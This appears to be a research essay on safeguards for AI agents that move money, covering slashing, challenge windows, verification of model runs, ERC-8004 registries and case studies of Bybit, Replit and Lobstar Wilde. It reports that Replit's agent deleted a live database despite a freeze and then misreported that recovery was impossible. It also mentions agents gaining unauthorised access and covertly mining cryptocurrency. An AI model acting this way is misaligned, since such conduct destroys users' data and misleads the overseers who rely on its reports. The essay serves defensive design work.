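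The dollar amounts assume that a validator has staked the minimum. On three-fifths of the networks, such a validator would lose about $52 or less for double signing. That would not deter anyone who could gain $100,000, although a validator with the minimum stake usually has too little influence to steal anything.

Many of these networks use the same software kit, Cosmos. Alston and colleagues consider imitation a likely reason that penalties cluster around 5%, so the clustering is weak evidence that 5% is the right amount.

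Many networks also remove an offender from the set of validators, temporarily or permanently. Permanent removal is hard to enforce because the same person can return under a new name. A delay on withdrawals, which can last up to 28 days, gives others time to find offences while the stake can still be seized. A bond on an agent needs a similar delay, or the operator could withdraw it before anyone noticed the misconduct.

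Cardano, one of the larger networks, has no automatic penalties. The Q network has a rare arrangement that leaves part of the decision to people. Its constitution defines the offences, but participants called root nodes propose each slashing and choose its size. Root nodes have often revealed their identity and expertise when applying for the role.

### Bad advice

Suppose a purchasing agent recommends a supplier, the company pays $10,000 in advance, and the supplier goes bankrupt before delivering. The signed recommendation shows what the agent advised, and the bankruptcy shows that the company lost money, but neither shows that the advice was bad when the agent gave it.

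The adjudicator would have to decide what the agent could have known, what a careful buyer would have done with that information, and whether the company would have chosen the same supplier anyway. Alston and colleagues explain that rules written in advance cannot cover every situation in which an agent has to use discretion, and that it is often hard to tell afterwards whether the agent broke a rule or made a reasonable choice that turned out badly. They expect agents to need penalties that leave room for discretion.

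Parts of the dispute can still be precise. The company might claim that the agent skipped a credit check its contract required, or that the operator ran a cheaper model than the one it had promised. Somebody else can check the second claim by repeating the computation.

### Finding one false step

Arbitrum and Optimism are rollups, systems that process transactions away from Ethereum and post the results there. Neither has to prove each result in advance. They use a bond and a challenge window:

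1. An operator processes the transactions, posts a hash of the result and locks a bond.
2. During the challenge window, anyone can process the same transactions and compare the result.
3. If nobody objects, the result becomes final and the operator can recover the bond.
4. If somebody posts a different result with a bond of their own, a smart contract finds out which one is false.

Repeating the whole computation in the contract would cost too much, so the two sides look for the first step on which they disagree. Suppose a computation has eight steps and the operator falsified step 6. Both sides start from the same data but end with different results.

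- They compare hashes of the computer's state after step 4. The hashes match, so the error comes later.
- They compare hashes after step 6. These differ, so the error is in step 5 or 6.
- They compare hashes after step 5. These match, so the error is in step 6.

The contract runs step 6 itself and slashes the bond of the side that gave the wrong result. Each round halves the number of steps left, so 8 steps (2³) take three rounds and about 1.1 trillion steps (2⁴⁰) take 40.

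An honest side can always win if it can afford the bond and get its messages onto the blockchain in time, even against an opponent with more money or supporters. It can calculate every hash correctly, while a dishonest side eventually has to defend a single false step.

Some systems divide the computation into more than two parts each round. AgentChain, a market for AI computing that its developers describe in the Ethereum Magicians thread *ERC-8004*, splits it into eight. It needs 11 rounds for four billion steps, compared with 32 with halving. The two sides exchange more hashes per round but wait for each other less often. AgentChain's challenge window is 24 hours.

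The windows on the large rollups are longer. In 2025, the window on Arbitrum's main network was about 6.4 days, and withdrawals from Optimism's main network took at least seven days. Repeating the computation takes far less time. Most of the window is there in case an attacker keeps a challenger's messages off the blockchain for several days, or the challenger's software fails.

Both rollups also have a security council, a group of people who can intervene if the dispute software is faulty. In August 2024, Optimism temporarily restricted who could take part in disputes after audits found flaws in that software.

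#### Paying somebody to check

A challenge window offers protection only if somebody checks the results. Suppose a check costs $0.50 in computing time and a successful dispute earns the challenger $200. Checking at random is then profitable only if more than one result in 400 is false. If operators are almost always honest, professional checkers lose money and stop, which makes cheating safer. The most reliable checker is therefore somebody with money at stake in the result, such as the company whose payment depends on it.

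In AgentChain, the winner of a dispute collects both bonds, so an operator who expects to be caught could dispute its own false result from a second account and win its bond back. The false result would still fail, but the attempt would cost the operator very little. Destroying part of every forfeited bond would prevent this, but it would leave less money for honest challengers and victims.

### Actions that can wait and actions that can't

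A challenge window suits a $10,000 payment that is due in 30 days. The operator posts the model's decision to approve the invoice, and the gate holds the money for a week. If a challenger shows during that week that the agreed model would have refused, the company still has its $10,000, and the bond pays for the dispute.

The method doesn't suit urgent actions, such as selling shares in a falling market or shutting down an overheating machine. Holding such an action for a week would make it useless. If the gate instead lets it through at once, the only safeguard left is the threat of slashing, because a successful dispute a week later can't reverse the sale at the original price.

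For some payments, a third party can remove the wait. On rollups, firms check a withdrawal themselves, pay the user immediately for a fee and collect the money when the window closes. Advancing $10,000 for seven days costs about $19 at 10% annual interest. The firm bears the loss if the result is false, so it has good reason to check it. But a third party can't do the same for a share sale or a machine shutdown.

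### When two honest runs disagree

Halving works only if two honest runs give exactly the same hash at every step. Runs of a language model often don't, because different chips add numbers in different orders and so round differently. A difference in the last digit changes the whole hash. If an operator and a challenger ran the same model honestly on different chips, halving would lead them to an operation that both had done correctly, and the contract would slash one party's bond.

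*Verde* (2025) solves this with a software library, RepOps, that makes every supported chip carry out floating-point operations in the same order, so honest runs match in every digit. The customer gives the job to several providers. If their answers differ, a referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and recomputes only that operation. The customer gets the right answer as long as at least one provider is honest.

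This takes far less computation than a zkML proof, but at least two providers have to run the job, and a chip may be slower when it can't use its default order. The providers also need to be independent. *Verde* warns that they could collude, or suffer the same fault because they all rent machines in one data centre. A smart contract can't easily act as the referee yet, because the virtual machine that runs Ethereum's contracts has no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

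TAO (Yao et al., 2025) accepts small differences between results instead. It sets a tolerance for every operation in the network and lets providers use their ordinary software. If two results differ by more than the tolerance, the two sides narrow the dispute down to one operation, much as on a rollup.

There are two kinds of tolerance. One comes from the mathematics of rounding. When a chip adds up *n* products of the form *ab* in the usual 32-bit format, the error is at most about

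*n* × 2⁻²⁴ × (the sum of the products' sizes)

For 4,096 products whose sizes add up to 100, this allows an error of about 0.024. An honest provider never exceeds the limit, and a program can check whether a provider has. But real errors are much smaller, so a provider could cheat and still stay within it. TAO therefore also measures how much honest runs differ across several types of chip. These measured limits are 100 to 1,000 times tighter, or between 0.000024 and 0.00024 in the example. Since an honest run on an unusual chip might exceed them, a small committee votes on cases that fall between the measured limit and the looser one.

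TAO slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by 0.3%. In tests, no attack changed a model's answer while staying within the measured limits. TAO's contracts ran on a test network.

For a gate, TAO is easier to adopt because operators can keep their existing software, while Verde gives a clearer verdict because honest results have to match exactly. TAO also depends on an honest committee, since a majority of its members could slash an innocent provider. Neither system tests whether the model's advice was good, and nor does a zkML proof, so if the right model recommended the bankrupt supplier, the operator wins the dispute.

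### ERC-8004: a public record of verdicts

ERC-8004 offers a common place to record such checks. People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed the standard in August 2025. It defines three blockchain registries, which record agents' identities, ratings from their clients, and checks of their work (validation).

In the version of the standard that Ethereum publishes, validation has two steps:

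1. The agent's owner or operator names a validator and submits a hash of everything needed for the check, including the input and output.
2. That validator answers with a number from 0 to 100. It may use only 0 for "failed" and 100 for "passed", or values in between, and it can add a link to its evidence.

The registry stores the hash, the validator, the agent, the number, the time of the last update and a label. It doesn't specify how the validator reaches its answer. The validator can run the job again with a bond at stake, verify a zkML proof, check a TEE's attestation or ask a trusted judge. According to *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a single trusted agent, a committee or a staked service could rerun the job.

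The standard leaves rewards and slashing to whoever runs the validation service. If a validator lies, the registry records the false result but does not slash anyone's stake.

An agent with a score of 0 can also still make a payment unless a separate gate checks the score and blocks the payment. A contributor to the *ERC-8004* discussion describes such a gate. Alice puts Bob's fee in escrow, and the contract releases it when a condition they agreed on is met. The condition could be a group vote, a repeat of the job by a third party they both trust, a proof that Bob ran the job in a TEE, or the end of a waiting period in which Alice raised no dispute.

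The same gate could hold a $10,000 payment to a supplier, but it would have to check more than the score. Three features of the registry could otherwise let a bad payment through:

- The operator chooses the validator. It could pick a lenient one, or create one itself, so the gate has to accept only validators that the company has approved.
- A validator can change its answer. The standard allows this so that a provisional result can precede a final one. A gate that pays on a provisional 100 can't recover the money when the final answer is 0.
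- The registry can return an average. If nine friendly validators answer 100 and a strict one answers 0, the average is 90.

Only the agent's side can request a validation, and an operator who has cheated has no reason to request one. The contract that holds the operator's bond would therefore have to treat a missing validation as a failure, or let the victim start a dispute outside the registry.

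#### Status and use

The validation registry is the least developed part of ERC-8004. In April 2026, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* listed it only on test networks, while a working group finished the procedure for TEE attestations. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left it out because it contained so little. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no deployment on the main networks of Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain or Base up to 13 May. In September, Singh wrote in *What is ERC-8004?* (2026) that the developers had withdrawn the registry for rework and that it was still not part of the official release. Teams that need validation use separate providers, such as EigenCloud. ERC-8004 as a whole was still a draft.

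The identity registry has grown quickly. Xiong and colleagues counted about 173,000 agents on the three networks by mid-May, and the monitoring site ASPERN counted 941,317 registrations in October. Few registrations represent working agents. Xiong and colleagues found a valid description and at least one working service address for only 3% of registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base. ASPERN could read a description for 22% of the registrations it counted.

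Without validation, only the ratings remain, and they are too easy to manipulate to decide whether a bond is forfeited. An agent's owner can't rate the agent from the account that owns it, but can open another account for free. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Smart Chain and Base. They classified 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as parts of coordinated groups of fake accounts. When they removed these reviewers, 87% of the rated agents on Base had no valid ratings left. If a contract slashed a bond whenever an agent's average rating fell too low, a competitor could trigger the slashing for a few cents.

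The number of ratings is also a poor measure of the number of agents behind them. According to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), BNB Smart Chain has 62% of the registered identities but only 2% of the ratings, while Base has about 11% of the identities and 79% of the ratings. Given the share of fake reviewers on Base, many of its ratings probably reflect manipulation rather than work.

### A disputed vote at UMA

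Some systems use a human vote when no program can settle a question. UMA provides smart contracts with answers to questions about the outside world. Polymarket, where people bet on future events, uses it to settle many of its markets. Somebody proposes an answer and locks a bond, typically $750 on Polymarket, and the answer becomes final if nobody disputes it within about two hours. Repeated disputes go to a vote among people who have staked UMA's token, with one vote per token. Voters on the winning side earn rewards, and those on the losing side lose a little of their stake.

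Polymarket users traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April 2025. UMA's voters settled the market as "yes" in late March, although the two governments didn't sign a deal until 30 April.

Critics accused a large UMA holder of casting about five million tokens, roughly a quarter of all the votes, through three accounts to win a bet. Tenadome, a Polymarket user, rejected this and said that the large holders who vote in every dispute had decided the vote. According to Tenadome, many of them had links to UMA's team and didn't bet on Polymarket, and they disregarded Polymarket's clarification of the question to collect their rewards and avoid a penalty for voting with the minority.

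Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own clarification and called the situation unprecedented. It refused refunds, saying this "wasn't a market failure", and promised to work with UMA to prevent a repeat. In August 2025, UMA's token holders voted to let only accounts on an approved list propose answers for Polymarket. That should reduce careless proposals, but the same token holders still vote on disputed ones.

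The accusation of a corrupt bet remains unproven, and a quarter of the votes isn't a majority, so many other holders must also have voted "yes". The case is worrying even if Tenadome is right. UMA has no independent record of the truth to check votes against, so it pays voters for agreeing with the majority. A voter who thinks the answer is "no" but expects the large holders to vote "yes" earns more by voting "yes". The system works well when voters expect each other to choose the true answer, but badly when a few large holders are known to lean the other way, which could easily happen on a question such as whether an agent's advice was careless.

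### How little influence it takes

An adjudicator can be captured without anyone controlling a majority. Suppose five people decide whether to slash a bond, and each independently makes a mistake in 10% of cases. The majority is then wrong in about 0.9% of cases. If a dishonest operator controls two of the five, it needs only one of the other three to make a mistake, which happens in

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

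of cases. Controlling two seats thus makes a wrong verdict about 30 times as likely. In the terms of the previous section, this lowers the chance that misconduct leads to slashing, and a competitor on the panel could raise the chance of slashing an honest operator in the same way.

The security of a token vote depends on how much the voters would lose by cheating. They keep their tokens after voting, so they lose money only if the price falls. Suppose the deciding holders own tokens worth $10 million, and a scandal would reduce the price by 20%. A corrupt verdict would then cost them $2 million, which is more than enough to protect a single $100,000 bond. But if the same holders decide on 50 such bonds in one week, $5 million is at stake, and they could profit by cheating on all of them at once. A token vote is therefore safe only if the total value of the bonds it decides stays below a limit,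 however small each bond is.

It would help to bar people from deciding cases in which they have an interest, as courts bar judges. This is almost impossible when voters are pseudonymous, because nobody can tell whether a voter owns the bond or the agent, or has bet on the outcome. Q's root nodes and the human panel in AgentCity are better suited to judging bad advice, since a named person can declare an interest and has a reputation to lose. But named people are easier to threaten or bribe, and users have to trust whoever appoints them.

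The parties can also give the adjudicator less to judge. The contract could make the bond forfeit if the agent recommends a supplier without a credit report issued by a named agency in the past 30 days, rather than for "bad advice" in general. An adjudicator can verify that from signed records in minutes. But the company would have no claim on the bond if the report was clean and the supplier went bankrupt anyway, so it would have to insure against that loss or sue.

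## Real losses, and which of them a gate would have prevented

The earlier sections use invented invoices and suppliers, so the designs also need testing on real losses. In one documented case, signers at an exchange approved a theft. In another, a coding agent deleted a live database, and in a third, an agent gave away its tokens by mistake. No AI agent took part in the exchange theft, but the case is relevant because every signature on the transfer was valid.

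### Bybit

On 21 February 2025, staff at the Dubai-based cryptocurrency exchange Bybit were making a routine transfer of ether, Ethereum's currency, from a cold wallet (one whose keys are kept offline). In a statement dated the same day, Bybit (2025) said an attack had masked the signing screen and altered the wallet's smart contract logic. More than 400,000 ether and staked ether, worth over $1.5 billion, went to an unknown address.

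Bybit's wallet was a product called Safe, which makes a payment only after several people approve it. Bybit required at least three approvals, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said everyone's screen displayed the correct address (CertiK, *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*). But what they signed replaced the wallet's program with one that let the attackers empty the wallet.

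A week later, the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) published the wallet team's explanation that attackers had taken over a Safe developer's computer and used it to propose the disguised transaction. Outside researchers found no flaw in Safe's smart contracts, which had correctly carried out the signed transaction. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

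Nobody reversed the theft. ForkLog quotes Zhou's count of 21 April 2025, when 3.84% of the money (about $54 million) was frozen, 68.57% was still traceable, and 27.59% had "gone dark". The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit's $1.5 Billion Hack*, probably published later, puts the untraceable part at more than $868 million. Bybit promised to cover the loss itself, with a loan if necessary. Its customers depended on that promise because, as Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* notes, cryptocurrency has no equivalent of the federal insurance on US bank deposits.

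### Replit

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software, deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was trying out the agent at the time. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any change to live systems.

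The freeze seems to have consisted of instructions to the agent, since nothing blocked the command. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* counts eleven warnings in capital letters. It also explains that the app's test and live versions shared one database, which Lemkin's team had not realised.

The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces his later post saying that the rollback had worked. So the deletion was serious but reversible, and none of these accounts estimates the loss in dollars. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, according to NDTV, promised a refund and an investigation. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but that explanation deserves little weight because the same model was wrong about the rollback.

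### Lobstar Wilde

Nik Pash, an engineer at OpenAI, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde an X account and a wallet with $50,000 in it. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and sending them to people who asked it for money.

*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which Pash published as pashpashpash, describes the rest. In February 2026, an error made the agent's conversation impossible to load, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent read its old messages and picked up the habit of giving, but didn't learn that it already owned 52 million tokens. When somebody asked for about $320 for medical treatment, it bought roughly $300 worth of tokens, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for what it had just bought, and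 sent everything.

Pash values the tokens at $450,000. Oramas (2026), in *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User*, values them at $250,000 at the time of the transfer and says the recipient got only about $40,000 for them because the market was too thin. Nobody returned the tokens. But the publicity increased trading, and the agent earned a fee on every trade, so Pash found more than $300,000 in the wallet by the end of the day. *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* mentions speculation that the episode was a stunt. That is unproven, but Pash is the only source for the detailed explanation.

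### What each kind of gate would have done

The answers in this table are counterfactual. Nobody has repeated these events with a gate in place, and the answers assume that nobody could have bypassed the gate.

| Requirement | Bybit | Replit | Lobstar Wilde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval proof | Theft passes | Stops the deletion if Lemkin must sign it | Stops the gift if Pash must sign it and reads the amount |
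| Policy proof | Stops the theft if the policy covers changes to the wallet's program | Stops the deletion | Stops the gift if the policy limits its size |
| Model proof | Irrelevant, as no model decided | Deletion passes | Gift passes |
| Attestation | Might reveal the false screen | Deletion passes unless the attested program blocks it | Gift passes unless the attested program blocks it |
| Bond | Does not deter the thieves, could repay part of the loss | Might deter carelessness at Replit | No use if Pash posts it himself |

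#### Approval

Bybit's signers had already given the approvals that a gate would require. ERC-8150's zero-knowledge proof would not have prevented the theft. It handles only token transfers, so it would have blocked the replacement of the wallet's program, but the attackers could instead have put their own address in the bundle and shown the signers Bybit's. AP2 keeps language models away from the screen where the user approves. This does not protect the user if the screen's supplier has been hacked. The signers needed a second device, running software from a different supplier, to decode the transaction before they signed.

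Approval looks much more useful in the other two cases, because nobody had tampered with a screen and neither owner wanted the action. But a coding agent may run hundreds of commands a day, and a user who has to sign them all will soon stop reading them. Requiring signatures only for large transfers and for deletions in live systems makes more sense.

#### Policy

A rule that Bybit's wallet could pay only the company's own hot wallet would have missed the attack if it applied only to payments, because the signers approved a change to the wallet's program. The rule would also have had to cover program changes and be hard to amend. If the same people could amend it through the same screen, the attackers would have had them approve the amendment first.

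Almost any limit on gift size would have prevented the Lobstar Wilde loss. At the two valuations, $300 bought between about 35,000 and 62,000 tokens, so the agent sent roughly 800 to 1,500 times the intended amount. Even a limit of ten times the usual gift would have stopped the transfer. A limit in dollars needs a source of prices, which somebody could manipulate, but a limit of 1% of the balance per gift can be enforced without one.

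None of these rules needs a zero-knowledge proof, because the gate has access to everything they refer to. In the Replit case, a database permission would have been enough.

#### Model and hardware

A model proof would not have prevented Lobstar Wilde's mistake. The model may have run correctly on a conversation that was missing the important fact. There is also no sign that Replit had swapped in a different model.

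The case for attestation at Bybit is stronger than the case for the other two mechanisms. Safe said that its interface's source code had no known flaw, but Communications of the ACM describes an altered program running in the signers' browsers. Attestation is meant to detect this kind of difference between the published code and the code that runs. However, the interface would have had to run inside a TEE, and an attacker who controls a developer's computer may be able to publish the altered program as an official update with a matching hash.

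#### Bonds

North Korea's hackers would not have posted a bond. Safe's developers could have, and this might have made them guard their computers better. To make them bear the full expected harm, with half of all failures slashed and 1% slashed by mistake, the bond would have to be

$1.5 billion / (0.50 − 0.01) ≈ $3.1 billion

which is twice the amount in the wallet.

Replit might have separated its databases earlier if it had had money at stake, although bad publicity made it start within days. Lobstar Wilde's operator, Pash, was also the victim, so a bond he posted would only have paid him back. An outside insurer would have had to decide whether he had lost $40,000 or $450,000. Insurance would also have tempted other owners to have their agents send tokens to a friend and then claim it was an accident.

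### Caps, delays, backups and second approvals

The next table is also counterfactual, except for the two entries marked as fact.

| Measure | Bybit | Replit | Lobstar Wilde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Disappears with the old program unless something outside the wallet enforces it | Does not apply, though a limit on deleted records would | Limits the loss to the cap |
| Delay | Helps if somebody inspects the pending transaction with other software | Gives Lemkin time to cancel | Gives Pash time to cancel |
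| Backup | No help | Fact: restored the data | Cannot restore tokens |
| Second human approval | Fact: failed, with at least three signers | Probably stops the deletion | Probably stops the gift |

No single measure would have prevented every loss, but each had a simple remedy. Lobstar Wilde needed a cap on transfers. Pash had in effect set a cap of $50,000 by putting that much in the wallet, but the strangers' gift raised the amount at risk to about ten times that without his making that choice. A note in a file that the agent had received 52 million tokens as a gift might also have prevented the mistake. OpenClaw, the software that ran the agent, saves such facts before it shortens a long conversation, but this conversation crashed before OpenClaw could save them.

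Replit has since adopted the simple remedies. According to its *Development and production* documentation, the agent connects to a development database, so its work doesn't directly change live data once an app is published. Its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* documentation says that the automatic snapshots include connected databases. Separating the databases is more important than taking snapshots, because restoring a backup can't undo an email to a customer or help someone who needed the deleted records before they were restored.

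Bybit is the hard case because its three signers all relied on the same false display, so they gave little more protection than one. If each signer had used independent software and had a 90% chance of noticing the fraud, all three would have missed it only once in a thousand attempts. A day's delay on any change to the wallet's program would have given somebody time to check it independently. Keeping the money in separate cold wallets did limit the theft to the contents of one.

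All of this depends on something enforcing the measure. In several incidents that AI laboratories disclosed in 2026, their agents accessed outside systems without authorisation, and no gate of the kind described here was in place to stop them.

### When a proof would add something

Allen and colleagues explain that proofs and TEEs are mainly for users who don't trust somebody else's computation. Pash ran the agent and owned the wallet, so he could have set a cap and trusted it without either. Bybit could similarly have decoded its transaction on its own computer.

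Lemkin, by contrast, couldn't see that the two databases were the same, because Replit ran the system. Evidence that the agent had no access to the live database would have been useful to him before he relied on the freeze. An attestation could provide that evidence if it covered the program that hands out database credentials. But he could also have kept the live database with another company and never given Replit the password, which would have been simpler and required less trust.

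Proofs become more valuable if an insurer is involved. Suppose the insurer covers an agent only if every transfer is capped at $500. After a large loss, the owner has a strong reason to claim that the cap was in force. If a public smart contract enforces the cap, the insurer can check the contract. If private software enforces it, an attestation made at the time of each transfer is better evidence than the owner's word, provided the owner doesn't control the hardware. The insurer might also have fraud rules it won't show to customers, and a proof of the ERC-8354 kind would let the gate apply those rules without revealing them.

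### Should agents have cryptocurrency at all?

Several of the designs give agents wallets, or rely on smart contracts to hold funds and bonds. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that this access is itself a new source of harm. They identify three problems:

- **Autonomy.** No bank can freeze the account or reverse the payment, and a harmful contract can keep running after its creator has gone.
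- **Anonymity.** An address doesn't reveal who controls it, or whether a person or an agent does.
- **Automaticity.** A contract pays as soon as its conditions hold, so an agent can hire people who would never trust it, including criminals.

Their main example is an agent that is told to increase its holdings however it sees fit and launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Shutting down the agent doesn't stop the contract, which continues to attract victims.

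The three losses support the part of this argument about reversal. Replit's agent and Lobstar Wilde both made mistakes with valid access, but Lemkin recovered his data and Pash did not recover his tokens. Bybit, a large exchange, had frozen less than 4% of the money after two months of effort, even though most of it was still traceable. The three losses provide little evidence about anonymous agents or agents that hire criminals, which remain possibilities rather than documented harms. Marino and Juels cite one suggestive case, in which Alibaba researchers found that an agent had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being instructed to.

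The paper gets a detail of the Lobstar Wilde case wrong. It says the mistake raised the price of SOL, a major cryptocurrency, by 32%, but press reports say it was the Lobstar token's price that rose. The error doesn't affect the argument.

Marino and Juels accept that the properties they describe have gaps. Exchanges can identify customers who convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, issuers of some dollar tokens can freeze them, and Ethereum's history has been rolled back at least once. They argue that AI agents add scale, frequent errors and goals that nobody intended to familiar blockchain crimes. A survey by Allen and colleagues also warns of unstoppable agents and rogue contracts, but Juels co-edited it, so it isn't independent support.

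The objection is strongest against designs that give an agent control of spendable money. In ARS, the business agent receives the user's funds, and a gate on that release does not control what happens to them afterwards. The objection is weaker against ERC-8150, where the contract moves the tokens and the agent can only submit transfers that the user has signed. Most of the remedies that Marino and Juels want researchers to study are similar restrictions, such as spending limits, wallets that need a human signature, reversible transactions and kill switches for contracts. Their argument therefore supports using smart contracts to restrain agents and being very reluctant to let agents create contracts or hold wallet keys.

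Many of the designs could also work without cryptocurrency. AP2 works with cards, where a customer can often dispute a payment, and ARS can run on ordinary payment software. A bank or insurer could hold a bond and correct a mistaken forfeiture. This is usually the better choice for a company buying from known suppliers. A blockchain is more useful when the parties have no institution they all trust, but they must then decide whether anyone can change the gate's program. Any bug is permanent if nobody can, but if a group of signers can, an attacker may trick them into replacing the program, as happened at Bybit.
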